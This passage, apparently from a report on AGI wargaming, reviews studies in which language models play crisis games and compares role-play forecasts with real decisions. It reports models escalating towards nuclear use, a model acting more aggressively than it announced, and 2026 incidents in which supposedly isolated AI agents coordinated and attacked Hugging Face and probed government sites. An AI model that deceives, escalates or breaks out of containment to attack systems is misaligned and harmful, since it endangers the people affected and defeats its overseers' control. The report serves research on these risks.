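Smith and colleagues plan to repeat Robot Insurgency with some of the advantages that earlier participants wanted. One future group might be able to identify the attacker quickly, and another might start with better-protected infrastructure. If a group that learns on the first day that AI agents are responsible still recommends much the same measures, rapid attribution may matter less than the first four groups believed. If it instead recommends calling Beijing at once, attribution has changed its advice. Testing whether the call would help would require a player representing the Chinese government.

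## Games played by language models instead of people

Adding a Chinese team to RAND's exercise would require more experts who are available for an afternoon, and they are scarce. According to *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, a typical analytical wargame costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Organisers have particular trouble finding Chinese or Russian players with links to their governments.

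The article proposes giving roles to large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One of its three writers works for Scale AI, a company that uses these models to develop military decision systems. Models can play the same crisis hundreds of times, which would end the shortage of runs that limits exercises with people. But the extra runs help show what officials would do only if the models make choices similar to people's.

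### How an automated game works

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, built a game with most of the usual parts. Eight copies of one language model each lead an invented country for 14 turns, and each turn represents a day. The game works like this:

1. Each copy receives a role prompt, a written briefing on its country's history and goals and on what it may do.
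2. Every turn, each copy writes a short private assessment, then picks up to three actions from a menu of 27, which runs from peaceful diplomacy to a nuclear strike. It can also send messages.
3. Fixed rules adjust figures such as each country's military capacity. A separate language model then describes the consequences, taking over part of the facilitator's job. In other automated games, a person does the adjudication.
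4. Software logs every message, action and stated reason, and adds the results to the next turn's briefing.
5. The researchers run the game again from the same start, then change one condition, such as the opening situation, and repeat the whole set.

Rivera and colleagues ran ten games for each combination of five models and three opening situations, for a total of 150. The Intelligence Rising facilitators took almost four years to collect 43 games.

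The menu makes games easy to compare, but a model choosing from it cannot make a move that the designers never considered. *Shall We Play a Game?*, by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, reviewed 100 works from 2020 to 2025 on AI in wargames and sorted games by how freely the players and the adjudicator can improvise. In chess, neither can. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate freely but fixed rules settle their moves. In a seminar game, both can improvise. The review found that research was moving quickly towards open-ended games, but that few researchers had tried to automate games in which both the players and the adjudicator improvise. Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercise are close to that kind.

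### The escalation study of 2024

Rivera and colleagues measured how aggressive the models were by scoring every action: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping things as they are, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for nuclear use. A country that took one de-escalatory, one posturing and one non-violent escalatory action in a turn would score 14. The scores rise steeply because the researchers judged that each step up does far more harm than the last. They also tried two other scales.

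None of the models de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the 14 turns, even when the game began without a conflict. GPT-3.5 escalated most, with its average score in the neutral opening rising from 10.15 to 26.02. All the models tended to build up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat did so rarely. The fifth model was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches models to follow instructions and avoid harm. Nuclear strikes, which it once justified with "We have it! Let's use it," made up about 7% of its actions.

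No people played this game, so it cannot show whether officials would have behaved differently. Rivera and colleagues point to earlier wargames in which people were more cautious, but those games had different rules and scenarios.

### Experts and simulated teams in one crisis

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) directly compared human players with language models in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 people with government, military, intelligence or academic backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a fictional 2026 crisis in which an American carrier group meets many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait.

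In the first move, each team recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's level of training. As in RAND's exercises, the second briefing did not depend on the team's first recommendation. In every game, the president had used the weapon, and it had killed members of the Chinese militia. The team then had to respond to China, which was randomly assigned either to seek escalation or to try to preserve the status quo.

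GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all long superseded, each played the same crisis 80 times, ten for each of the eight combinations of conditions. In each game, a single model wrote the discussion among a team's six members and then gave the team's choices.

The players had 21 possible actions across the two moves. Lamparth and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between people and GPT-3.5 in how often they chose 16 of these actions. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more capable models matched people on fewer actions. However, with 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, a difference would not be significant even if a model chose an action in 60% of games and people chose it in 50%.

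People and models responded similarly to the three randomized conditions. China's attitude affected the choices of people and of all three models. The weapon's accuracy affected neither people nor models, and the crew's training affected only GPT-3.5. This suggests that a model's choices might correctly show which changes in a crisis affect decisions, even if the choices themselves are wrong. But only one of the three conditions had any effect on people, so this is a small test.

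Other differences were harder to dismiss:

- All three models favoured holding fire unless fired upon more than people did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also readier to let the AI weapon do the targeting.
- The president's instructions included avoiding escalation with China. Adding those instructions to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels.
- The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to discuss their way to an agreement.
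- Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the team's choices.

The most serious problem for anyone who wants to automate an AGI exercise is that language models can make similar choices whether they are playing pacifists or sociopaths. These exercises depend on players having different goals, so a model playing a cautious Chinese government is of no use if it makes the same choices as one playing a reckless Chinese government.

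When the researchers had a model write a longer conversation between the advisers, the team's choices became more aggressive. The researchers settled on about 1,050 words per move after seeing these results. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, longer discussions brought aggression closer to the human teams' level, but all three models then chose too many actions. An analyst without human teams to compare against could not know which length was right.

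### Newer models and student groups

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, on four simulations that American universities had run with groups of students. The simulations were about the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire in the United States. Each group played one country or organisation and picked an economic, a security and a political action from short menus. The models received the same briefings and menus.

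The models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% of the time in the second, which the wildfire simulation did not have. The menus had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the models played badly. Each role seems to have had only one student group, and a second group might have disagreed with the first just as often. Students are also a weaker standard than the experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study. Still, agreement was lowest in the Arctic game, which is more like an AGI race because states competed, and highest in the wildfire game, where the players mostly had to cooperate.

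The models' explanations were a poor guide to their actions. The explanations were mostly about stability, cooperation and reducing risk, but all six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The students also escalated, but less. The models agreed with one another slightly more than with the students, so adding more models to a game does not add fully independent players.

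### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set language models against each other as the leaders of two nuclear powers. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended move and privately chose its actual move, from a 30-step ladder between complete surrender and all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally an accident rule replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told that it was an accident.

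Because announcements and actions were separate, Payne could measure deception. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but it went beyond its announcement in most of its more aggressive moves. The results also depended heavily on whether the scenario set a time limit:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
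| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that its opponents began to ignore its threats. When a deadline was about to end the game in defeat, it escalated sharply and often won. All six of its wins in 12 games came in games with deadlines, which would happen only about 3% of the time if the wins were distributed at random. But the deadlines came with different stories, such as a threat to a regime's survival or a feared first strike, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the story.

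At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when it was losing. A model's move led to all-out nuclear war three times, and Gemini chose it in one of those cases. In the main text, Payne says the accident rule caused the other two by pushing GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the top of the ladder, but in several footnotes he writes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself. This discrepancy affects his argument that safety training left GPT-5.2 with a final restraint even under extreme pressure.

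The briefings probably account for some of the aggression. Some included the phrase "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage. Payne suggests that models may use nuclear weapons readily because they lack the fear that restrained leaders in 1962. He also considers that people may be less restrained than they seem, since no great-power crisis has yet put them under enough pressure. His games had no human players, whose choices could have helped decide between these explanations. He thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

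### An AI race with two moves

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI race directly, using a game simple enough to check whether the models understood it. Seven models played as companies in races with two to five competitors, and the two-company version copied an earlier experiment with people.

In each round, a company develops its AI safely and advances one step, or unsafely and advances one and a half. The race lasts at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on has a 20% chance of being the last, so the average is nine. The company in front at the end wins 100 points, or shares them in a tie. It may then lose everything, including the small rewards it earned each round. The chance of this is the share of its rounds in which it chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Companies that finish behind do not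 face this risk.

For a two-company race that happens to last nine rounds, with a maximum risk of 60%, the rules give these average payoffs:

| Choices | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 |
| A unsafe once, B always safe | 103 | 8.6 |
| A always unsafe, B always safe | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| Both always unsafe | 27.2 | 27.2 |

The best plan against a rival that is always careful is to cut corners exactly once. One unsafe round is enough to finish first and adds a risk of only about 7%. If both companies keep trying to stay ahead this way, they end up in the bottom row, where each earns less than half of what it would have if both had been safe.

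Pham and colleagues first checked whether the models could recall the rules, keep track of the race and calculate payoffs. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the position or get the expected payoff wrong. Giving the models correct arithmetic or changing the required answer format could change their later choices, even though the game was the same. Models that chose unsafe development about equally often could respond quite differently to a rival's moves or to falling behind.

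These results are exploratory, and the game leaves out nearly everything officials argue about. But its simplicity made the mistakes visible. In a long AGI crisis with no correct answers, a model could misread the situation just as badly and still explain its move convincingly.

### What cheap repetition can show

Automated games let researchers change one thing at a time. The AI Futures Project's two runs with a cautious Washington and a cautious Beijing were far from that controlled. Models could play each version 400 times from an identical start, which would reduce the margin of error on each success rate to about five percentage points. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses this approach to study old questions about war. Its players either attack or do nothing each period, and the researchers vary the basic game to test the effects of more players, communication and a known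 end date.

Automation also makes it easier to vary the opening. CSIS argues that designers of human games tend to pick the most frightening starting point, so that every course of play leads to war. With models, they could write a dozen openings and see which conclusions hold in all of them. Other researchers can also rerun a published game or adapt it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), for example, applies Rivera and colleagues' approach to possible future conflicts.

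But 400 runs give a precise measure only of how the model plays. If the model has a bias that people don't share, every extra run repeats it. One likely source of bias is the text that models are trained on. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they de-escalate, and that models may have picked up this emphasis, but they did not test the idea. The problem could be worse for AGI games, because a model may have been trained on AI 2027, the arguments about it and decades of fiction about rogue machines. If its game then ended with a misaligned AI deceiving its developers, the model might be reproducing a story from its training data.

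Models also have no career or country to lose. Officials who recommend a strike may think about their families, the next election or an inquiry afterwards. People playing officials in a game don't face these consequences either, but some remember facing them. The concern predates language models. Lamparth and colleagues note that when the US military tried replacing human players with computer models in early wargames, play became more "rational" but led to more nuclear use.

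The role of the AI is an exception. A person plays it in the AI Futures Project's exercise, but a language model in that role is itself an AI, and its choices are direct evidence of how that model acts in the game. They are weaker evidence of how a future superintelligence would act, because today's model, like a human player, would have to imagine one.

### People and models at the same table

Organisers can also use models to help human players instead of replacing them. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes trials by the CIA and In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with American intelligence agencies. In-Q-Tel's Snow Globe software uses language models to run open-ended games. It can play characters, invent injects and adjudicate any move that a player describes in words. Brennan and colleagues consider the models' tendency to make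 things up useful here, because an adjudicator has to invent plausible results that nobody planned.

In April 2025, six people used the system to work out a response to a geopolitical crisis between countries with made-up names. Each player had an AI assistant running on GPT-4o and chose the assistant's character from a list that included a pacifist, an aggressor and a strategist. The players used their assistants to look up facts, compare options and draft recommendations.

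The players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three quarters said that their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Neither figure is possible with six responses, so it seems that only four of the six players answered the survey. The trial studied how people and AI work together and had no group playing without assistants, so it provides no evidence on whether models choose as people do.

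The characters worked better than the pacifists and sociopaths in Lamparth and colleagues' study. The aggressor, for example, listed military options when asked, and the tactician pointed out immediate problems to a player without being told to. But in earlier tests with a much smaller model, Mistral 7B, the characters often drifted towards diplomacy whatever their instructions. If every player at an AGI exercise had an assistant built on one such model, all the teams could get advice with the same slant, and the organisers might mistake the resulting calm for the players' own judgement.

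## Whether role-play predicts real decisions

Lamparth and colleagues judged language models by how closely their choices matched those of human players. That comparison helps to predict officials' behaviour only if human players choose roughly as officials do. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School tested this with real past disputes. They disguised each dispute, gave it to people who didn't know the outcome, and checked which methods led to the decision the parties had actually made. In 2005 Green could find no other research comparing the methods this way.

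### Nine disguised conflicts

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, used six conflicts, four of them from Armstrong's earlier experiments. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three more, which come last in this list:

- Artists' Protest: Dutch artists demanded financial support from their government, which gave in.
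- Distribution Channel: An appliance maker proposed selling its products through supermarkets, and won a long-term commitment.
- 55% Pay Plan: American football players and team owners argued over revenue, and the players went on strike for most of the regular season.
- Zenith Investment: Managers at British Steel disagreed about an expensive new technology, and the company bought two plants.
- Nurses Dispute: Nurses went on strike over pay, and a government agency appointed a mediator.
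- Panalba Drug Policy: The board of a drug company had to decide what to do about a product when its interests conflicted with those of consumers.
- Personal Grievance: An employee of a New Zealand students' association challenged the pay grade her manager had set for her job.
- Telco Takeover: The American phone company Alltel tried to buy all of CenturyTel and ended up with only its mobile business.
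- Water Dispute: Iraq and Syria came close to war in 1975 over the water of the Euphrates.

For each conflict, everyone chose from the same list of three to six possible decisions. Some people, mostly students, read the description and picked the most likely decision, usually alone. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, received the material by email. The role-players, also mostly students, each read a role, met the people playing the other roles, and acted out the dispute until the group reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour. They then marked the option closest to their group's decision. No facilitator ruled on whether a move had worked.

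In the six-conflict study, random picks would have been right 27% of the time. Averaged across the conflicts, people using their own judgement were right 28% of the time (207 forecasts), game theorists 37% (99 forecasts), and role-playing groups 64% (158 forecasts). The role-play forecasts took by far the most work, requiring 933 participants.

The lone judges may not have known enough, so Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, sent the conflicts to specialists, such as industrial relations experts for the pay disputes. The table gives percentages of correct forecasts, combining their results with those of Green's 2005 study. It leaves out Panalba, in which nobody played the consumers.

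| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Experts' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' Protest | 17 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 29 |
| 55% Pay Plan | 25 | 13 | 18 | 29 | 60 |
| Distribution Channel | 33 | 15 | 38 | 23 | 75 |
| Telco Takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Zenith Investment | 33 | 35 | 36 | 22 | 59 |
| Personal Grievance | 25 | 35 | 31 | 43 | 60 |
| Water Dispute | 33 | 51 | 50 | 75 | 90 |
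| Nurses Dispute | 33 | 64 | 73 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 32 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did best in every conflict, and expertise made almost no difference. Experts with less than five years' experience were right 36% of the time, against 29% for those with more. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong surveyed 77 academics, students and practitioners, who expected novices playing roles to do worse (40%) than experts (about 45%) or game theorists (50%). When the journal *Interfaces* published the expert study, INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* quoted Green applying the finding to Western leaders' predictions about Iran's nuclear ambitions.

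Green and Armstrong's explanation is that conflicts are too complicated for one person to think through. The parties act and react many times, and change in the process. A group playing the roles doesn't need to predict each reaction, because somebody at the table supplies it.

Repetition improved the results further. When Green took the most common decision among all the groups that had played a conflict, it was right in seven of the eight cases. For example, if each group has a 60% chance of reaching the real decision and a 20% chance of reaching each of two others, the real decision will be chosen more often than either of the others among ten groups about 86% of the time. But this works only if the groups make different mistakes. In Artists' Protest, most groups failed to predict that the government would give in completely, so taking the most common decision didn't help.

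### The Euphrates dispute

By 1975 Syria had dammed the Euphrates and started to fill the reservoir, which reduced the flow into Iraq, a country that depended on the river for almost all its water. Both countries were military dictatorships aligned with the Soviet Union, and both had massed troops on their common border. Saudi Arabia called them together to try to prevent a war. Participants saw the countries under invented names and had to decide whether Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would voluntarily release more water.

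In a dispute between Iraq and Syria over water, nine of the ten groups of students who role-played the two sides ended with Syria releasing water, which is what happened. When people forecast the outcome alone, about half of the students' 35 forecasts were right, as were four of the experts' eight. Someone forecasting alone has to guess whether Iraq's threat is a bluff and how much water Syria could give up without looking weak. In the role-play, students playing Syria could make an offer and see how the students playing Iraq reacted.

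This was role-play's best result, but the game theorists also did well, getting six of eight right. One more correct answer would have put them at 88%, almost level with the role-players.

The options were also crude. Green asked five people to rate how well each option matched the real outcome, and most did not think the release of water matched it completely. One objected that the option implied Iraq would get enough water to meet its needs, which the real agreement did not state. The groups predicted a settlement instead of a war, but did not show that they could predict its terms. The terms of an AI treaty would matter a great deal, because a promise to slow down would achieve little if nobody could verify it.

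### Imagining the other side

People who have to predict an opponent's behaviour are often told to put themselves in the opponent's shoes. Green and Armstrong called this "role thinking" and tested it on nine conflicts in *Role Thinking* (2011). Naval postgraduate students, who counted as experts, were right in 31% of 101 forecasts, and second-year organisational behaviour students were right in 33% of 107. Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time. When groups of novices acted out the same conflicts, they were right 60% of the time.

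Deciding how Beijing will respond to Washington in a written scenario is close to role thinking. AI 2027 had advantages that these students' forecasts lacked, including months of revision and experience from many exercises. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that thinking carefully about each side is enough to predict its decisions.

Nobody plays China in RAND's Day After AGI exercises, so participants have to imagine how Beijing would respond to their advice. On this evidence, their guesses may be little better than chance. The exercises may be a better guide to what an American committee would recommend. In Panalba, where players took the parts of board members and the other side was absent, the role-played boards reached the real decision 76% of the time, compared with 34% for people judging without role-play. That is only one case, and game theorists did even better on it, at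 84%.

### The objections and the replies

The *International Journal of Forecasting* printed several commentaries with the 2002 study. One of them, *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002), responds to many of the objections and rejects most of them. Armstrong was not a neutral judge, because he had reviewed the paper and told Green that the journal would accept it if he answered the reviewers' substantive concerns. Armstrong's own earlier experiments had also supplied 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts.

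The most obvious weakness is the small number of conflicts. Armstrong calculated that, if game theorists and role-players were equally accurate, results like those in the first six conflicts would occur 3% of the time. He also removed conflicts one at a time, and role-play kept a large lead. With eight conflicts and role-play ahead in all of them, the probability fell to 0.4%, or one in 256. These calculations address chance but do not show that the eight resemble other conflicts. Green acknowledged this and suggested that, by choosing conflicts with readily available information, he might have picked ones poorly suited to game theory.

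Two commentaries, one by the forecasting researcher Paul Goodwin and one by Ido Erev, Alvin Roth and colleagues, suggested that game theorists might forecast some types of conflict better than others. To address this objection, Green chose his three new conflicts to resemble problems that game theorists had already tried to forecast, such as a company entering a rival's market or two parties sharing a limited resource. Game theorists' accuracy on these was 39%, up from 26% on the five earlier conflicts that involved interaction, but role-players reached 63%.

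Most of the game theorists never built a formal model of the conflict, so the experiments compared role-play with game theorists' opinions, not with game theory at its best. Green (2002) replied to the commentators in *Embroiled in a conflict*, maintaining that their concerns did not threaten his conclusion but saying that a replication by advocates of game theory would be valuable.

Using students as players may be another weakness, because undergraduates are poor stand-ins for steel executives. Armstrong argued that using students should have made role-play less accurate. Most of them had little experience of role-play and some may not have taken it seriously, while the game theorists had volunteered and knew that Green would publish their names. Careful casting made little difference. In eight of the 17 Zenith Investment groups, Green gave the chairman's role to "natural leaders" and the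 finance and planning roles to people good with numbers. Five of those eight groups matched the real decision, as did five of the other nine.

Green also recruited ten people with relevant experience, including union negotiators and professional mediators, to role-play the Nurses Dispute in two groups. Neither group had reached an agreement after an hour and a half, though both named the real decision when he asked what would have happened. Two groups are too few to show that experience makes negotiations slower, but a four-hour game played by real diplomats might end before they agree on anything.

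The short list of outcomes is harder to defend. Participants can pick the right outcome only if someone has listed it, and for most of the conflicts the researchers wrote the list after they knew how the dispute had ended. In a live crisis, the list might not include the real outcome. Green's usefulness ratings partly address this problem by giving credit for near misses. Role-play forecasts averaged 6.6 out of 10, compared with 4.3 for game theorists' forecasts and 4.1 for random choices. But the raters scored the same lists, so the ratings don't measure how role-play would do without one. Green called for tests on conflicts that were still unresolved.

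### What AGI games lack

Green's role-players had to reach one decision in an existing dispute. Neutral, informed observers had described each dispute, and in several cases people who knew the dispute well had checked the description. An AGI game begins from an invented crisis. If the description is wrong about how quickly AI research accelerates, the players may respond realistically to a situation that never occurs.

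Most AGI games also involve a long chain of decisions. If a game reproduces each major decision correctly 62% of the time, and errors are independent, it would get five in a row right only about 9% of the time. At the accuracy Green got by combining groups, seven out of eight, the figure would be about 51%, but AGI games rarely offer enough comparable runs to combine in this way.

In Green's conflicts, the outcome was whatever the parties decided, such as whether the football league dispute ended in a strike. In Intelligence Rising, dice and the facilitator's rulings also affect the outcome, so the game could reach the wrong future even if the players chose exactly as real governments would. No student in these experiments played anything like a superintelligence, so they provide no evidence that people can predict one by playing it.

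The experiments better support using AGI games for a narrower purpose, to find out how a few parties might respond to one another at a single decision point. They also suggest that role-play can reveal a risk even when its most likely outcome is wrong. Armstrong and a colleague studied a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley. The estimated chance that the talks would end with the contract being cancelled was 12% from people using unaided judgement and 42% from role-play. Agreement was the more likely outcome under both methods, but the contract was cancelled. The role-play estimate was high enough to justify preparing for that.

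### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

An accurate game is only useful if the people making decisions pay attention to it. Between 1962 and 1967 the Pentagon ran the SIGMA games, a series of political and military games about American involvement in Vietnam. The players included McGeorge Bundy, the National Security Advisor, and Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. According to *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024), each game took almost 1,000 hours of work to design and run.

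The Hoover Institution's archive copy of the *Sigma I 64 Final Report* records a game played from 6 to 9 April 1964. Three teams of about 15 people from the government, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies played two moves, and the organisers decided the outcomes without fixed rules.

*1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* describes a game in which General Earle Wheeler, then the Army's chief of staff, led the team playing North Vietnam. The American team repeatedly tried to bomb North Vietnam into giving up and failed each time. According to Robert Johnson, a former State Department official, Hanoi responded by sending more troops south. The game ended with the Americans still bombing and South Vietnam in a worse position than ever. In 1962, the team playing the communist side had explained that it wanted to win "even though it might take years", while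 the Americans seemed to want only to avoid losing.

Events followed a similar course. The United States began a sustained bombing campaign and sent ground troops in 1965, and Saigon fell ten years later. The Hoover Institution adds that the games accurately predicted when the bombing would start and when marines would land at Da Nang. Organisers often set the dates in a game, so this accuracy may reflect their planning more than the players' choices. The American team's behaviour is better evidence that role-play can predict real decisions. Officials playing the US government kept choosing to bomb, as the real government later did, even though bombing went badly in the games.

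John McCone, the director of the CIA, and George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, both played and recorded that the games had made them less confident in bombing. In 1964 Ball asked the Secretary of State why the government was considering air attacks after a game had shown that they would not work. But Bundy, LeMay and the Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, attacked the games as useless and biased. LeMay's side thought the games gave too little weight to air power, and McNamara thought they emphasised human emotions over rational calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Johnson.

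The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that officials from five agencies had also secretly studied whether bombing would persuade Hanoi to stop fighting, and had doubted from the start that it would. The president escalated anyway. The game format alone therefore doesn't explain why the SIGMA results were neglected, since a conventional analysis with a similar conclusion also failed to prevent escalation.

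Green describes a similar case in business. In the late 1990s, executives at the New Zealand company Contact Energy played rival electricity generators to see how a new market would work. The result contradicted their beliefs about how companies would and should behave, so they ignored it. A manager later admitted that the exercise had "already foretold the future", at the company's expense. People tend to learn most from a game when its result is unexpected, but that is also when they can most easily dismiss the game as flawed.

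These cases are also famous because the games were right. The many games whose predictions failed get little attention, so neither case shows how often a surprising result should be believed.

### Safety delays in games and at AI companies

No Intelligence Rising team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. The closest real counterpart to such a decision came in September 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan for an October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

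OpenAI's situation resembled the players' in that it had a nearly finished product, a specific safety problem and strong competitors. Its delay counts against reading the games as evidence that AI companies never delay a release. But GPT-6.1 Astra is far from the game's last level of AI, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market. It could wait without giving a rival permanent control of the future, which players feared when they refused to wait.

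The companies also paused training. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training again and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

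These pauses are more like the ones that players of Intelligence Rising sometimes agreed to before anyone reached AGI, though each real pause was a single company's decision rather than an agreement among several teams. An earlier change at Anthropic fits the race pattern better. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In a close race, a company that follows such a rule would behave much like the players did, even if it might pause with a larger lead.

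### Slow governments

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising thought governments usually acted too late and found it hard to write regulation that stayed relevant. Real governments have passed some laws, such as New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced AI and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). But the European Union has postponed duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

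On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce the accord.

This is a fairly close match in substance, since the companies' own promises came before any binding federal rules. The match in speed is harder to judge because a turn in Intelligence Rising lasts two years. The accord came 11 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, which would count as an immediate response in the game. The game also has no European Union or state legislatures, which produced much of the actual law. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which could make federal policy faster or just add another office.

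### Talks between the United States and China

In the games, the two governments usually negotiated late, and the few agreements they reached often failed because somebody cheated. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

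The incident channel closely resembles the back channel that all four groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted, so that prediction of what officials would find useful has held up well. The dialogue is much weaker than the treaties in the games because, as announced, it did not commit either side to slow down. It shows that the two governments can agree to talk, as players often did, but doesn't test whether they could keep an agreement that required sacrifices.

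The timing is encouraging because games of Intelligence Rising tended to end best when talks started early. But the day after the announcement, Trump said the United States was not going to put the brakes on AI. The next exchange is due by November and may show whether the dialogue has any substance.

### An attack with no known culprit

RAND's participants faced a cyberattack and learned only a week later in the story that autonomous AI agents were behind it. From 11 to 13 July 2026, real AI agents broke into Hugging Face. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.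 About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The delay before anyone identified the attackers was very similar in RAND's exercise and the real attack, though probably by coincidence. The real attack was smaller in almost every other way. It happened during a company's test, and the company could find its agents and move to contain them. RAND's attack was worldwide and deadly, and nobody controlled the agents. METR thought the real agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. There is no sign that the US government had to choose between confronting China and asking for its help.

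RAND's researchers imagined such an attack, and the participants contributed only advice on how to respond. Two of the participants' requests, faster identification of the attacker and ways to isolate infected systems, would have been useful in July, but one company's response is a weak test of advice meant for a national emergency.

### Grading a scenario and grading a game

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project published a grading of the predictions in its written scenario, AI 2027, against events, and it updated the grading in July. This makes the scenario easier to check. A self-assessment has limits, but other people can check it against the scenario's dated claims.

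No organiser of an AGI exercise appears to have graded its results in the same way. The Intelligence Rising facilitators came closest, with a favourable impression of the game's pace of AI progress, but that pace was their own assumption. The comparisons above have a similar weakness, because they match broad patterns with events chosen afterwards, and a reader could choose other events.

Organisers could do better by publishing what happened in each run and treating the share of runs in which an event occurred as a forecast of its probability. If China stole a leading American model in 30 of 40 runs, for example, the forecast would be 75%. A standard way to score forecasts is to square the error, so lower scores are better. The organisers would score 0.06 if the theft happened and 0.56 if it did not, while always saying 50% would score 0.25 either way. Across dozens of such questions, readers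 could see whether the games predicted events better than always saying 50%, or better than a written scenario.

Most results are hard to check because they depend on the starting position. For example, nobody can compare players' decisions in the AI Futures Project's exercise with real ones until something like its opening situation occurs. Organisers could still ask each group for dated predictions about the following year before the session ends, and test those whether or not that situation occurs.

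## What played exercises show that written scenarios do not

A game that forecasts poorly can still be worth playing if it reveals something its designers would have missed. The economist Thomas Schelling made the best-known argument for this in "The Role of War Games and Exercises", an essay in the 1987 book *Managing Nuclear Operations*.

### Schelling's impossibility theorem

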